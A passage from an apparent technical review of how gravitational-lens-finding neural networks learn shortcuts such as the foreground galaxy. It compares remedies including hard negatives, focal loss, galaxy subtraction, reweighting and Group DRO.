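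To find out which new images had helped, Vincken and colleagues added the real lenses and the hard negatives separately. With only the lenses, the network found 90 of the 110 in its top 500, barely more than before. With only the hard negatives, it did better. Because there were 12 times as many negatives as lenses, they also trained ten networks with just 380 randomly chosen negatives each. The benefit remained, which suggests that each hard negative helped AstroVink more than each real lens. Only the combination of lenses and negatives found all 110.

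However, the non-lenses in the test came from the same collection of inspected and rejected objects as the new negatives, so the test probably overstates the improvement.

Results from a real search support this suspicion. The researchers ran the retrained network on all 1.08 million objects from Euclid's first search. Volunteers had never been shown about 6,300 of its 10,000 highest-ranked objects. When people inspected these, they found only 34 new grade A or B candidates. Almost all the rest were presumably false positives, of kinds that the earlier networks had not ranked highly enough for anyone to see, so retraining on those networks' mistakes could not have been expected to prevent them. However, the 34 included several lenses with edge-on disc galaxies, which the original catalogues lacked.

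### Hard negatives that are really lenses

An object that looks enough like a lens for a network to classify it as one may be a real lens. If 5 percent of the 4,200 expert-rejected objects in the Euclid ablation were real lenses, the training set would contain 210 lenses labelled as non-lenses and 1,478 labelled correctly. About one lens in eight would then train the network to reject lenses.

The loss function can make this worse. Vincken and colleagues and, for their visible-band network, Fogliardi and colleagues used focal loss, which concentrates training on images that the network gets wrong:

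$$L = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p .$$

Here $p$ is the score for the labelled class and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on difficult images. Both teams also gave lenses extra weight. If a real lens is mislabelled as a non-lens and the network correctly gives it a lens score of 0.9, then $p$ is 0.1. With the ordinary loss, this image contributes 22 times as much as a correctly labelled one with $p$ = 0.9. With $\gamma$ = 2, as in the Euclid ablation, it contributes almost 1,800 times as much. The same emphasis on images with low $p$ helps a network learn from a few unlensed ellipticals among many easy non-lenses, so the benefit of focal loss depends on how accurately the difficult images are labelled.

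Fogliardi and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by re-examining 1,160 candidates with low average grades. They relabelled 76 as lenses, kept 351 as non-lenses and left out 733 because they could not decide. Leaving out ambiguous objects makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the examples closest to the boundary the network has to learn. Even so, the 280 that did so much harm came from the 351 they kept as non-lenses.

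### Subtracting the foreground galaxy

Instead of balancing the galaxy between the classes, developers can remove its light from the images. The difference images in *HOLISMOKES -- XI*, mentioned earlier, do this with two colour bands:

$$\text{difference image} = g - \alpha i ,$$

where $g$ is the blue image, $i$ the red one, and $\alpha$ the ratio of the galaxy's brightness in the two bands.

The galaxy does not cancel out completely because the blue images are blurrier than the red, with a typical blur of about 0.76 arcseconds compared with 0.58. The subtraction removes too much light from the galaxy's centre, and since the total brightness cancels, a faint blue ring must remain farther out. For a point source with these blurs, the ring would be brightest about 0.6 arcseconds from the centre, close to the smallest Einstein radius in the training set (0.75 arcseconds). The researchers set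 negative pixels to zero, which hides the dark centre but not the ring. Blurring the red image to match the blue would reduce the residue, but they avoided this extra processing step.

Simulated and real lenses also differ in how $\alpha$ is calculated. The researchers calculated it for the simulations from the galaxy before adding arcs, but for real lenses they had to use catalogued brightness, which can include some of the arcs' blue light. When it does, $\alpha$ is too large and the method removes too much of the galaxy. The method also removes any arc that has the same colour as its deflector.

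Difference images, in which the foreground galaxy has been subtracted, gave poor results on their own. Adding them to the original images slightly improved a small convolutional network but did not help a deeper one. Using both would not prevent the shortcut, because the galaxy is still visible in the originals.

### Changing what training minimises

The remaining methods keep the images and change how much each one affects training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small subgroup has little influence. In set B, unlensed ellipticals are 2.5 percent of the training images.

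Reweighting gives each subgroup the same total weight. The three subgroups in set B are lenses with an elliptical, non-lenses with an elliptical, and non-lenses without one. If each counts for a third of the loss, the best score for an elliptical without an arc falls from 0.68 to 0.10, the same as in set A. Reweighting can therefore have the same effect as matched negatives without new images. However, the few images in a small subgroup then have to represent all the others like them. Reweighting also cannot help with lenses that have no elliptical, because set B contains none.

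A stricter method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever subgroup is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta) ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in subgroup $g$. Take error rates in place of losses. The galaxy rule is wrong about every unlensed elliptical, so its worst error rate is 100 percent. A rule that requires both cues misses 10 percent of lenses and wrongly flags 5 percent of unlensed ellipticals, so its worst error rate is 10 percent. Group DRO would prefer the second rule, even though the first has the higher average accuracy on set B. In practice, the training program updates the network on all subgroups at once and steadily increases the weight of those with high losses.

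This method can fail if the network memorises the exceptions to its shortcut, because the loss is then close to zero even in the worst subgroup. Stopping training early and penalising large weights help limit this memorisation. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each subgroup, where $n_g$ is its number of images and $C$ a constant, gives small subgroups more influence on training.

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a set with equally many images from every subgroup. This is quick, and it works if the earlier layers already extract the intended cue but the last layer gives it too little weight. It would not work if the earlier layers had lost the arcs, which Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest can happen with intended cues.

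### A comparison with very few exceptions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under deliberately difficult conditions. Most of their training sets were like the tissue images described earlier, with 800 images in all and only eight in each rare subgroup. They also used a real collection of 1,507 ovarian follicles, in which size happened to correlate with maturity.

Two of the methods were Group DRO and last-layer retraining. The other three use explanations of what the network has learned:

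- **Projection** finds the direction $v$ in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue. It then replaces each set of activations $a$ with $a - vv^{T}(a-\bar a)$, where $v$ has length 1 and $\bar a$ is the average for images without the cue. Every image then has the same value for the cue.
- **A sensitivity penalty** adds a term to the loss that grows with the network's response to changes along $v$.
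- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** is the method described earlier, which expands the training data with generated images that fooled the network.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. Counterfactual distillation was the most consistent, although it did not improve accuracy on one version of the hospital data. It can create images for a subgroup that has few or none, whereas Group DRO and last-layer retraining need real examples from every subgroup.

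The conditions put last-layer retraining at a particular disadvantage. If its balanced set came from the training images, it could contain at most 32 images, eight from each subgroup, because the smallest subgroup has only eight. The last layer of ResNet-18, the network in the study, receives 512 numbers for each image, so 32 images can hardly determine its weights. In the original experiments with this method, the balanced set was a quarter the size of the full training set.

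The comparison may also understate how well Group DRO works. Developers normally use it from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender applied every method to a network that had already learned the shortcut. Counterfactual distillation had the advantage of a second network trained on balanced data, which nobody would have in practice.

The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried each method with true labels and with labels obtained by sorting heat maps into groups, and found that sorting worked poorly for complicated cues and very small subgroups. They also concluded that tiny subgroups in the validation set made the choice between settings or versions of a network unreliable.

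Astronomers are in a better position because catalogued colours and brightness identify most large ellipticals, and surveys contain far more unlensed ones than any training set needs. With thousands of real examples available, adding them is simpler than giving extra weight to eight. The methods for small subgroups could be more useful for lenses with disc galaxies, which are the scarce subgroup. The 1,060 disc candidates in the latest Euclid catalogue should be enough to try these methods.

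### When another cue takes over

Removing the galaxy cue does not ensure that a network learns the arcs. The training error stays large until the network learns another cue that reduces it, and the most available one may also be a shortcut. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a cue, their networks relied on size rather than shape.

*HOLISMOKES -- XI* gives two examples of unexpected cues in lens finding, one of which involves the galaxy's position in the image. The researchers normally shifted each training image by a random amount of up to five pixels. When they left every galaxy exactly centred, the AUC of their main network fell from 0.991 to 0.833. They suspect that the network had learned to use small differences in position.

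The second cue was a difference in blur. Where the red image was much sharper than the one in a neighbouring band, a lone elliptical appeared to have a bluish halo that resembled an arc blended with its deflector. Several networks gave high scores to unusually many galaxies in these areas, although unlensed ellipticals made up more than a quarter of their non-lens training examples. Adding a fourth colour band, or giving the network images of the PSF, largely removed the effect. The network had lacked information about blur, but someone who counted only the flagged ellipticals might have blamed the galaxy shortcut and added more ellipticals.

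A remedy can also introduce a new cue. In the real-data stage of the Euclid ablation, Fogliardi and colleagues rotated the lenses by quarter turns to get more examples, but only flipped the non-lenses. Wilde and colleagues had found that a network could use the orientation of Euclid's PSF to detect rotated images and so predict the label. The same could happen here, because only the lenses would have a PSF turned on its side. Real survey images are not rotated, so the cue would not create false positives directly, but the network might learn less from the rotated lenses. Giving both classes the same rotations would remove the risk.

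### Keeping the useful part of the galaxy cue

Matched negatives, projection and subtraction can all remove useful information along with the shortcut. A network that ignored the galaxy completely would rank some promising candidates too low, as in the example of the faint smudge.

Astronomers can put this information back after the network has scored the image. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of lenses and matched non-lenses gives well-calibrated scores. A score of 0.99 then means that the arc-like features are 99 times as common in lenses as in non-lenses. Among massive galaxies, where about one in 150 is a recognisable lens, the odds are

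$$\frac{1}{149}\times 99 \approx 0.66 ,$$

which is a probability of about 40 percent. The same calculation is less reliable for other kinds of galaxy, because a network trained only on ellipticals may respond to them unpredictably.

The weight given to the galaxy then comes from counts of real lenses in the survey rather than from the developers' choice of non-lenses. Astronomers looking for unusual lenses, such as those with disc galaxies, can leave that weight out without retraining the network.
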